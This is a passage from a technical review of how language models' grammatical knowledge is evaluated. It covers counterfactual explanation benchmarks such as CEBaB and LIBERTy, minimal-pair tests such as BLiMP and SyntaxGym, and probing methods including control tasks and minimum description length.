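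Rewriting is imprecise, though. In one item, an editor changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant". The edit added a mention of noise but also removed the mention of the hotel, so the change in the model's output reflects both. For 176 edits, two people independently rewrote the same review with the same goal. In most of these pairs, readers' ratings of the two versions differed by no more than one star, a modest difference on a five-star scale.

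*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a successor for large language models, replaces the human editors with causal models and GPT-4o. The causal models specify how concepts influence one another, and GPT-4o turns the resulting values into texts of over 300 words. The three datasets cover job applications, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. To change an applicant's gender, for example, the researchers recalculate everything that depends on it, such as education and work experience, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The template, the author's background and all other random influences stay fixed.

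They added a measure for methods that only rank concepts. It checks how often an explanation correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on each output, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.74 on average across five models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o from 2024. It matches each text to a similar one that already has the changed value, using a model trained on the same task to judge similarity. It scored lower for GPT-4o (0.70) than for the small encoder DeBERTa (0.88). Having a language model rewrite the text scored only 0.49, although earlier work had found that rewriting did better than matching on CEBaB.

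Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB favors methods that imitate human editors. That may be part of the reason, but the two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one aspect and tried to keep everything else the same. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, so the correct answer depends on the invented causal model as well as on the classifier. A matching method can pick up these links from example texts, while a model that rewrites a single text has to predict them without those examples. Toker and colleagues did tell the rewriting model which concepts could change, but not by how much.

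They reply that the causal model need not be realistic, since the aim is to explain the classifier, not the world. This seems right as long as users want to know the total effect of gender, including its effect through education. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier gives different results for two applications that differ only in gender needs a CEBaB-style edit.

The paired texts also provide a direct measure of how much a concept affects a model's predictions. Toker and colleagues report that demographic concepts affect GPT-4o less than they affect models trained on the data, and suggest that its developers trained it to be less sensitive to them. Their figures for job applications fit this pattern, but in the interviews with nurses, changing race altered GPT-4o's predictions more than any other model's, by 0.72 compared with 0.35 for DeBERTa.

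## Sentence pairs that differ in one linguistic property

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ slightly, often by a single word, so that one follows a rule of the language and the other breaks it. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. This tests the model itself, whereas CEBaB and LIBERTy make a larger change, to one aspect of a whole text, and check whether an explanation predicts the effect. The test uses no saliency method, so a bad score can't be due to one.

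### How a pair isolates a property

The probability a decoder assigns to a sentence is a poor measure of whether the sentence is grammatical. It is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long sentences are improbable, and rare words also lower the probability. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but extremely improbable.

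A minimal pair keeps the words, length and structure the same except for one feature. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" are about the same animals and the same man, so a large difference in probability should come from the agreement between subject and verb. But a model that preferred plural verbs everywhere would also get this pair right. Researchers therefore vary the subject as well as the verb, as in the example from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*:

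| Beginning | "is good" | "are good" |
|---|---|---|
| The author near the senators | correct | wrong |
| The authors near the senator | wrong | correct |

The noun in between is a distractor, whose number is always the opposite of the subject's. A model passes only if both of these hold:

$$p(\text{is}\mid\text{The author near the senators})>p(\text{are}\mid\text{The author near the senators})$$

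$$p(\text{are}\mid\text{The authors near the senator})>p(\text{is}\mid\text{The authors near the senator})$$

Suppose a model gives "is" and "are" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 after the first beginning, and 0.12 and 0.20 after the second. It passes because "is" is more probable after the first beginning and "are" is more probable after the second. A model that always gives "is" the higher probability meets only the first condition, and one that matches the verb to the nearest noun meets neither. Random guessing passes a quarter of the time.

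If the second pair of probabilities were instead 0.20 for "is" and 0.12 for "are", the model would fail, even though the plural subject cut the ratio of "is" to "are" from 6 to 1.7. A model can therefore fail despite some sensitivity to the subject, if a general preference for "is" outweighs it. It can also get a perfect score without identifying the subject, by matching the verb to the first noun, because the subject is always the first noun here. Detecting this requires sentences in which the first noun is not the subject.

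### BLiMP

Tal Linzen and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2016. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. According to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), the models of the time performed poorly when the verb was far from its subject or other nouns came in between. In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Linzen generated their sentences from a grammar, which let them place harder material between subject and verb. They also added tests of pronouns such as "himself" and of negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that need a negation or something similar nearby.

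*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in one item or, sometimes, in word order. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the whole correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

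To check the pairs, 20 people judged five pairs from each set. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, while individuals matched it 88.6 percent of the time. The table uses the individual figure, so a model can score above it and still do worse than the majority vote. The 5-gram model is a baseline that predicts each word from the four before it.

| Phenomenon | Example (correct / wrong) | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Person |
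|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Ellipsis | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few / …one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
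| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Filler and gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
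| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

These results are for models from 2019 and earlier. The 5-gram column is still useful because it shows how much of a score could come from common word sequences. GPT-2's 78.3 on argument structure is only about six points above that baseline, while its similar score on negative polarity is 33 points above it.

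An average can also combine success on one half of a rule with failure on the other. English requires a missing object, or gap, after "what" ("Brett knew what many waiters find") and forbids one after "that". The models mostly rejected sentences that lacked a required gap, but failed to reject sentences with a forbidden one, such as "Brett knew that many waiters find". Despite the score of 81.3, Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the models had not clearly learned the relationship between "what" and its gap.

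### SyntaxGym

Hu and colleagues' 34 sets of tests became the online platform SyntaxGym. Each set contains about 20 to 30 items, and most items appear in four versions. Instead of whole sentences, the tests compare surprisal at one chosen region:

$$S(w\mid C)=-\log_2 p(w\mid C)$$

A word $w$ with a probability of 1/8 in its context $C$ has a surprisal of 3 bits. One test uses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found", where it turns out that someone kicked the child. "Forgotten" avoids the problem because it can't be the main verb, and so does adding "who was". The test measures surprisal at "found" in all four combinations, shown here with invented numbers:

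| | Without "who was" | With "who was" |
|---|---|---|
| The child … kicked in the chaos **found** | 12 bits | 7 bits |
| The child … forgotten in the chaos **found** | 8 bits | 6 bits |

A model passes if three conditions hold. In the short version, "found" must be less surprising after "forgotten" than after "kicked" (8 bits against 12). Adding "who was" to the "kicked" sentence must also make "found" less surprising (7 bits against 12). Finally, the gap between the two verbs must be smaller with "who was" than without it (1 bit against 4). This last condition controls for word choice. If the word "kicked" itself made "found" less likely, it would do so in both columns, and the gap would not shrink.

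The score is the percentage of items that meet every condition, and guessing gives about 25 percent overall. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) points out that a simple bias, such as preferring plural verbs, can't produce a high score under this rule. The 5-gram model never scored much above chance. GPT-2-XL did best, with more than twice the score of the weakest neural model, an LSTM.

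Hu and colleagues also compared these scores with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Apart from GPT-2, models with similar training data could have quite different grammar scores, and perplexity did not explain the differences. One drawback of the strict scoring is that, with so few items per set, a single item changes the result by three to five percentage points. The sets also cover only 16 of the 47 phenomena summarized in an introductory syntax textbook.

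### Other languages and newer models

Researchers have made minimal pairs for languages other than English by translating English templates, collecting examples from linguistics papers, or altering sentences from existing texts. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, compares these methods. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) adapted 11 of SyntaxGym's sets to Spanish and added 15 new ones.

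MultiBLiMP covers the most languages, with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, but tests only agreement. Jumelet and colleagues took sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changed the verb's number, person or gender. They first had to establish that the change is an error in the language. A plural subject before the verb takes a singular verb about 1 percent of the time in Dutch but 84 percent of the time in Turkish, so a model that gives the singular a higher probability in Turkish is right. They made no pairs where the annotated sentences clearly showed no strict agreement.

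The table gives accuracy in percent for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and for one chat version, which is trained further. "Rare" languages are the least frequent 60 percent in a large collection of web text, and "common" languages are the most frequent 10 percent.

| | Rare | Middle | Common | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
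| Gemma 3 27B, base | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 85.8 |

These models thus get English agreement almost entirely right. Most of their remaining errors are in languages with little training data, and making models larger is not enough to fix them. The small Goldfish models, each trained on one language, averaged 93.8 percent on the 70 languages they cover, slightly ahead of Llama's 92.6 and Gemma's 93.2 on the same languages.

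*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder phenomenon, negative polarity, in 33 languages with 12,866 pairs such as "She does not drink milk anymore" and "She drinks milk anymore". In English, all 12 multilingual models scored above 98 percent, while a 5-gram model scored 62.3 percent. Across languages, Gemma 3 27B averaged 97.9 percent and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 85.4 percent. Icelandic was the hardest language, with an average of 77.7 percent. Accuracy fell as the polarity item got farther from its negation, though less for larger models.

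The best overview of a wider range of phenomena is Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda's *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of 337 papers published up to July 2025. It pools the BLiMP scores from 11 papers that break them down by category. The median model scored above 85 percent on every kind of agreement, but below 75 percent on binding, argument structure, negative polarity, control and raising, quantifiers, and islands, which depend more on meaning than agreement does. The best models matched or exceeded individual people in 7 of 11 categories.

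The medians don't show how well current models perform, because they cover many small and old models, and the strongest one with a full set of scores was RoBERTa-large, from 2019. The near-perfect English results in BLiMPPI suggest that models no longer have serious trouble with negative polarity, at least, in English. It is less clear from these sources whether the same is true of islands and quantifiers.

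Some hard cases also come from particular languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) notes that models scored as low as 17 percent on long-range phenomena in a Japanese benchmark, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so something must have made the wrong sentences systematically more probable.

Model size seems to matter less for language than for factual recall. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) compared 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Size explained about half of the variation in the models' language scores and 81 percent of the variation in their factual recall scores. But the language score combines BLiMP with tests of word and sentence meaning, so it is weak evidence about grammar alone.

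### What else can make a sentence more probable

A model may prefer the correct sentence because its word sequences are common, rather than because the model has learned the rule. In Finnish, the 5-gram model solved 89.5 percent of the polarity pairs, while the three Qwen3 models solved 79.5 to 88.2 percent. Güven and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for pairs that the 5-gram model gets wrong. The multilingual models averaged 87.7 percent on those pairs and 94.5 percent on the rest. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest.

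The words after the critical one can also affect which sentence a model prefers. In an example from Warstadt and colleagues, a model might prefer "The cats are numerous" to "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous". Comparing just "are" and "is" after "The cats" avoids this problem, but it works only when the beginning of the sentence already determines the answer. The two methods gave similar results across BLiMP as a whole, although one model, Transformer-XL, had much lower whole-sentence scores on binding and agreement.

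Sentences with the same number of words can also differ in their number of tokens. If a tokenizer splits the correct verb into three tokens and keeps the wrong verb as one, the correct sentence has two more probabilities to multiply. Jumelet and colleagues found that models do worse when the correct form is split into more tokens. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does for BLiMP, can change which sentence scores higher. Suppose the correct sentence has a log-probability of −20 over five tokens and the wrong one −21 over six. The correct sentence has the higher total, but the wrong one has the higher average, at −3.5 against −4. The choice between total and average also matters in BLiMPPI, where some wrong sentences are shorter because they lack a word such as "not". Higher probability is equivalent to lower perplexity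 only when both sentences have the same number of tokens, though Güven and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

Templates give researchers control but make the sentences less natural. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP for sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about meaning. They say that "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is just as odd, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This reply is only partly convincing. Jumelet and colleagues found that models prefer the correct sentence less strongly when they assign a low probability to the sentence as a whole, so odd content can make a test harder even if it favours neither sentence.

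Changing one word does not always change only one property. "Boast" normally takes no object, so "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" counts as wrong. But "The spa boasts 10 pools" is fine, so a model has to judge which sense of the verb applies as well as which objects it allows. Some pairs in an Indonesian collection that *Copy First, Translate Later* rejected for its own tests depend on which sentence is more plausible, although both may be grammatical.

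Altering real sentences avoids templates but can produce pairs with no error in them. Removing the negation from "She will not read any book" gives "She will read any book", which is also acceptable because "any" can mean "whichever". Güven and colleagues asked people to check samples from 17 languages, and in 9.6 percent of judgements, the checker said that a pair lacked the intended contrast. For English the figure was 30 percent. The rate in the full benchmark was probably different, because the samples deliberately included the pairs on which models were most right and most wrong. The team later corrected or removed faulty pairs.

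### Asking the model for a judgement

Chatbot users would more naturally ask the model which sentence is correct than compare the probabilities it assigns to each. The two methods can give different results. Jumelet and colleagues describe an unsettled debate in which early work found GPT-3 poor at prompted judgements, and later work found that comparing probabilities gave better results. More recently, prompting has worked better for larger models.

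Training a model to chat also affects the two abilities differently. On MultiBLiMP, chat versions scored about three points lower than base models after allowing for size and model family. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 236 questions that ask for an explanation, such as what makes a remark ambiguous. The two base models it tested could explain almost nothing, while the chat versions did much better. Even the strongest of the 17 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had trouble with ambiguity and reference.

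Foster and colleagues conclude that further training adds linguistic skills piecemeal. Base models have learned to continue text and often don't answer questions at all, which is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. A low score on explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying grammar, which many fluent speakers know without being able to say why a sentence is wrong.

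### Whether the right word makes the difference

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examine where in the text the preference arises. They tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen2.5. For each pair, one prompt labels both sentences correctly, for example "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the sentences, so that the labels are wrong. The model should assign the second prompt a lower probability, and most of the change should occur at the "pivotal" tokens, here "herself" and "himself".

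Prins and colleagues calculate a perplexity of 1/p for every token and take the difference in each token's perplexity between the two prompts. Their first measure is the share of the total absolute change that falls on the pivotal tokens. The second is the average share per pivotal token, signed by direction, minus the median share of all tokens. Suppose 40 percent of the change falls on "herself", 30 percent on "himself", and the median token accounts for 1 percent. The first measure is then 0.70, and the second is 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34.

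Accuracy and the first measure were not correlated across the five tasks. On the second measure, pivotal tokens contributed more than other tokens, but their contribution was at most about 0.5 on two BLiMP tasks, pronoun gender and animacy. Full stops accounted for part of the rest in most models. On a set of ambiguous sentences, the pivotal tokens sometimes explained the entire change. Prins and colleagues infer that the models also rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones.

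The figure of 0.5 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If "herself" and "himself" accounted for the whole change, their shares would add up to 1 and average 0.5, so a perfect result would be about 0.5 by the formula in the paper's appendix. The results near 1 for ambiguous sentences, many of which have several pivotal tokens, are hard to reconcile with that formula, so the true maximum is uncertain. A control task also suggests a maximum below 1, because the measure peaked at about 0.6 on lists of nonsense words in which a single real word should have explained everything.

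Using 1/p also gives improbable tokens great weight. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises perplexity by 1,000, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it by only 8. Measured as surprisal, the second change is larger, at 2.3 bits compared with 1 bit. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity to capture such spikes, but an unrelated rare word can also produce one.

Even a perfect score would show only where the model's expectation appears. It appears at "herself", but the reason for it should be "Katherine", which is the same in both sentences. Yin and Neubig use contrastive explanations to look for that earlier word. The reason is even harder to isolate in the animacy task, because "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture" differ in number as well as animacy, and "some picture" is itself an unusual phrase.

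### What researchers have and have not tested

Graichen and colleagues' review shows that the evidence is narrow. Of the 337 papers, 91 percent included English and 69 percent studied only English. Thirty percent of the results came from BERT alone, and 58 percent came from BERT and its variants. Only 13 percent of the studies compared encoders with decoders. The studies focused mostly on part-of-speech categories, agreement and sentence structure, and few looked at binding, negation, ellipsis or the gaps that follow words like "what".

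Only 42 papers used a standard benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP, so what the field knows about the harder phenomena depends heavily on one set of English templates. The review includes accuracy scores for 113 languages, but 77 percent of the scores for agreement and related phenomena come from Jumelet and colleagues. In a statistical model of these scores, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital support for a language.

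Only 19 percent of the studies changed anything inside a model to test what caused its behaviour. This leaves a large gap, because a model could score 99 percent on agreement in several ways. It might store the subject's number and use it at the verb, or it might combine memorized phrases with rough cues that happen to give the right answer in the test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues suggest testing agreement with invented nouns, which would rule out memorized combinations. But success on that test would not show where the model stores the information that "author" is singular or how that information reaches "is". To study this, other researchers train probes on the model's internal representations, and Arora and colleagues adapted SyntaxGym's sentences for interventions.

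## Reading linguistic properties from internal representations

If a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators", its vectors may store the information that "author" is singular. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the vectors alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain the information in a form the probe can use.

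### Training a probe

1. Researchers freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. They run labelled sentences through it and save the vectors from one layer. For a property of a word they save that word's vector, and for a property of a sentence they often average the vectors of all its tokens.
3. They train the probe to predict the label from the saved vector.
4. They test the probe on sentences it has not seen and compare its accuracy with simple baselines.

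The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$:

$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, and the probe has weights of (1, −2) and a constant of −1. If the vector for "authors" is (2, −1), its score is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and a positive score means "plural". If the vector for "author" is (0.5, 1), its score is 0.5 − 2 − 1 = −2.5, and a negative score means "singular". A larger probe puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the answer, so it can detect patterns that a single weighted sum cannot.

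### Ten tasks that each target one property

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for models that compress a sentence into one vector. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and labelled most properties with an automatic parser. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with equal numbers for each possible answer.

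Conneau and colleagues put most of their design work into preventing the probe from using cues other than the property being tested. Long sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees, so they sampled sentences in which depth and length were not correlated. For tense and number, no word that carries the label appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe can't rely on memorizing that "announced" is past tense. For the odd-word task, they replaced a noun or verb with another that forms about equally common word pairs with its neighbours.

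The table gives accuracy in percent for three ways of making the sentence vector. The ceiling for tree depth, phrases, tense and number is the share of 200 automatic labels that a linguist judged correct. For swapped words and the last two tasks, it is the accuracy of a majority vote among human readers.

| Task | What the probe has to tell | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into German | Ceiling |
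|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Which of six length ranges the sentence falls in | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Tree depth | How many levels the grammatical tree has | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Top phrases | Which sequence of phrases makes up the sentence | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Swapped words | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
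| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Whether the object is singular or plural | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Odd word | Whether one noun or verb is a replacement | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Clause order | Whether two clauses have changed places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

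An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it can't identify the subject, but it still reaches 82.1 percent accuracy on subject number because other words in the sentence often share the subject's number. In 75.9 percent of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the most common number in the sentence. The corresponding figure for tense was 95.2 percent. Using different vocabulary for training and testing does not remove this cue. Sentences with subjects like "The author near the senators" would remove it for number, because the other noun has the opposite number.

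The untrained LSTM, which has random weights but uses pretrained word vectors, matches the LSTM trained to translate on the odd-word task and nearly matches it on tense. A high probing score therefore doesn't show that the model learned the property during its training. A higher score also isn't always better. All three tense scores exceed the ceiling, which is possible only if the probes reproduce some of the parser's mistakes or if the sample of 200 labels was unrepresentative.

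### What the probe learns by itself

With enough labelled examples, a strong probing classifier can learn a property from any vector that preserves the words. A large network could learn to parse sentences from vectors that encode only each word and its position. High accuracy is then due to the probe's training rather than to the model having encoded the property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Their control task for part of speech gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might always count as a preposition and "runs" always as an adjective. The model can't have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

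$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with two LSTM layers that read text in both directions. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted real part-of-speech tags with 97.3 percent accuracy and random tags, which it could only memorize, with 92.8 percent accuracy. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags (97.2 percent) but much worse at memorizing the random ones (71.2 percent), so its selectivity was 26.0 points.

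| Probe for part of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help here. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units helped and barely reduced accuracy. The larger probes also often labelled singular names ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a distinction of their own.

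Choosing a probe is harder for grammatical structure. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on, and in the control version each word always pointed to itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but only 89.0 percent accuracy. Some of the information about structure may be present in a form that simple probes miss, so choosing probes for their selectivity can hide it.

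Later papers criticized the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one tag in the control task. The best solution to the control task is pure memorization, which makes the task quite unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. This probe got 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points less than on the real one, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

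A probe can memorize the random tags more easily when the model's vectors clearly identify each word, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on the same vectors than for ranking models. It remains a standard check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same design for part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends it as a baseline.

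### Measuring how easily a probe learns

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy. Their score is the number of bits that a sender who has the vectors and their labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, transmitting that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the label's surprisal.

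The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the two build one as they go. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, and train again on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ blocks, of which block $k$ ends at example $b_k$, the description length is

$$L = b_1\log_2 K+\sum_{k=2}^{m}\ \sum_{j=b_{k-1}+1}^{b_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(j)}$$

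Here $q_{k-1}(j)$ is the probability that the probe, after training on the first $k-1$ blocks, gives to the correct label of example $j$.

An invented example shows how two equally accurate probes can differ. A dataset has 100 items, each with one of two labels, split into blocks that end at items 10, 40 and 100. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each to encode. On model A's vectors, the probe needs 0.4 bits per label for the next 30 and 0.2 for the last 60. On model B's vectors, it learns more slowly and needs 0.9 bits per label for the middle 30 and 0.2 for the last 60.

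- Model A: 10 + 12 + 12 = 34 bits
- Model B: 10 + 27 + 12 = 49 bits

Both probes end up equally good, but the property is easier to find in model A. Sending every label without a probe would take 100 bits, so the compression is 100/34, or 2.9, for A and 2.0 for B.

Voita and Titov trained probes to predict part of speech from ELMo's layers. Accuracy was 97.5 percent on the first layer and 97.3 percent on the second, and the order switched when they changed the random seed. Description length distinguished the layers more clearly, at 96,000 bits for the first and 115,000 for the second. At the embedding layer, below both, accuracy was misleading because it was higher for random tags (96.3 percent) than for real ones (93.7 percent). Description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones.

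Voita and Titov also tried a version that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. They report that the two versions agree, and they mostly do. One exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On ELMo's second layer, the block-by-block version needs fewer bits for the trained model than for one with random weights (55,000 against 65,000), while the other version needs slightly more (56,800 against 54,300).

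Description length and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer has the shorter description length, but the linear probe is more selective on the second (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first). Parts of speech seem easier to read from the first layer, while memorizing words is harder for the probe with the second, so neither result shows which layer represents parts of speech better.

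### Holmes and FlashHolmes

By 2023 there were many probing tasks but few comparable results. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes*, reviewed 274 studies and found that researchers had probed only three models on more than a fifth of the tasks. They gathered 208 English datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena and tested 59 models on them. The table gives the number of datasets of each type, as listed by Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*. The examples are based on the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air."

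| Type | Datasets | Example of what the probe has to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether the sentence is correct with "was" or with "were" |
| Syntax | 75 | That "cucumber" is a singular noun |
| Semantics | 67 | That a phrase gives the direction of the movement |
| Reasoning | 19 | That the sentence contains no negation |
| Discourse | 28 | Whether a passage carries the main point or supports another passage |

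Waldis and colleagues train a linear probe on vectors from the model's last layer. The probe's input is either a word's vector or the average over a phrase or sentence, depending on the dataset. They usually use 70 percent of the examples for training, 10 percent for development and 20 percent for testing, and they repeat this five times with different random seeds. They score the probe with macro F1, or with Pearson correlation if the labels are numbers. Macro F1 averages the F1 of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

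The mean winning rate ranks models by the percentage of comparisons with other models that each one wins. With three models and two datasets, a model that beats both rivals on one dataset and one rival on the other wins three of four comparisons, or 75 percent. The rate doesn't reflect how large the differences are, and adding new models to the comparison can change it.

The scores varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Average compression was 1.9 and average selectivity 0.31, although Waldis and colleagues calculated selectivity only for small models. They take these results as evidence that the probes are reliable. The selectivity figure may be weaker evidence than it looks, because they describe the control labels only as random and do not say whether each word keeps the same label. If every example had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new examples,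 however well it memorized the training examples. Selectivity would then mostly measure how far the real score is above chance, which would also explain why it rises with that score.

The models encoded morphology and syntax more strongly than semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues suggest that grammar often depends on neighbouring words, while identifying how two distant passages relate requires more context.

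Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders won 52 percent of their comparisons and six decoders won 21 percent. On the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech datasets, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not match the encoders BERT and RoBERTa. Part of the reason is that a decoder computes each word's vector from only that word and the ones before it. The word "her" therefore has the same vector in "I saw her" and "I saw her book", and no probe can distinguish the two uses from that vector. The decoder can still encode the difference in the vector for the next word.

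Using the last layer may also put decoders at a disadvantage, because that layer has to prepare the prediction of the next word. Graichen and colleagues found that the middle layers came up most often in 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to read. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture. Their result is good evidence that encoders' final vectors are easier to read than decoders', but not that encoders represent more grammatical information.

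Larger models did better in two model families, the decoder Pythia and the encoder-decoder T5. Results for morphology and syntax improved sharply once models passed 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5, then slowly after that. Results for the other types of linguistic property improved more steadily. T5 models won about 40 to 70 percent of their comparisons, and Pythia models won about 20 to 60 percent.

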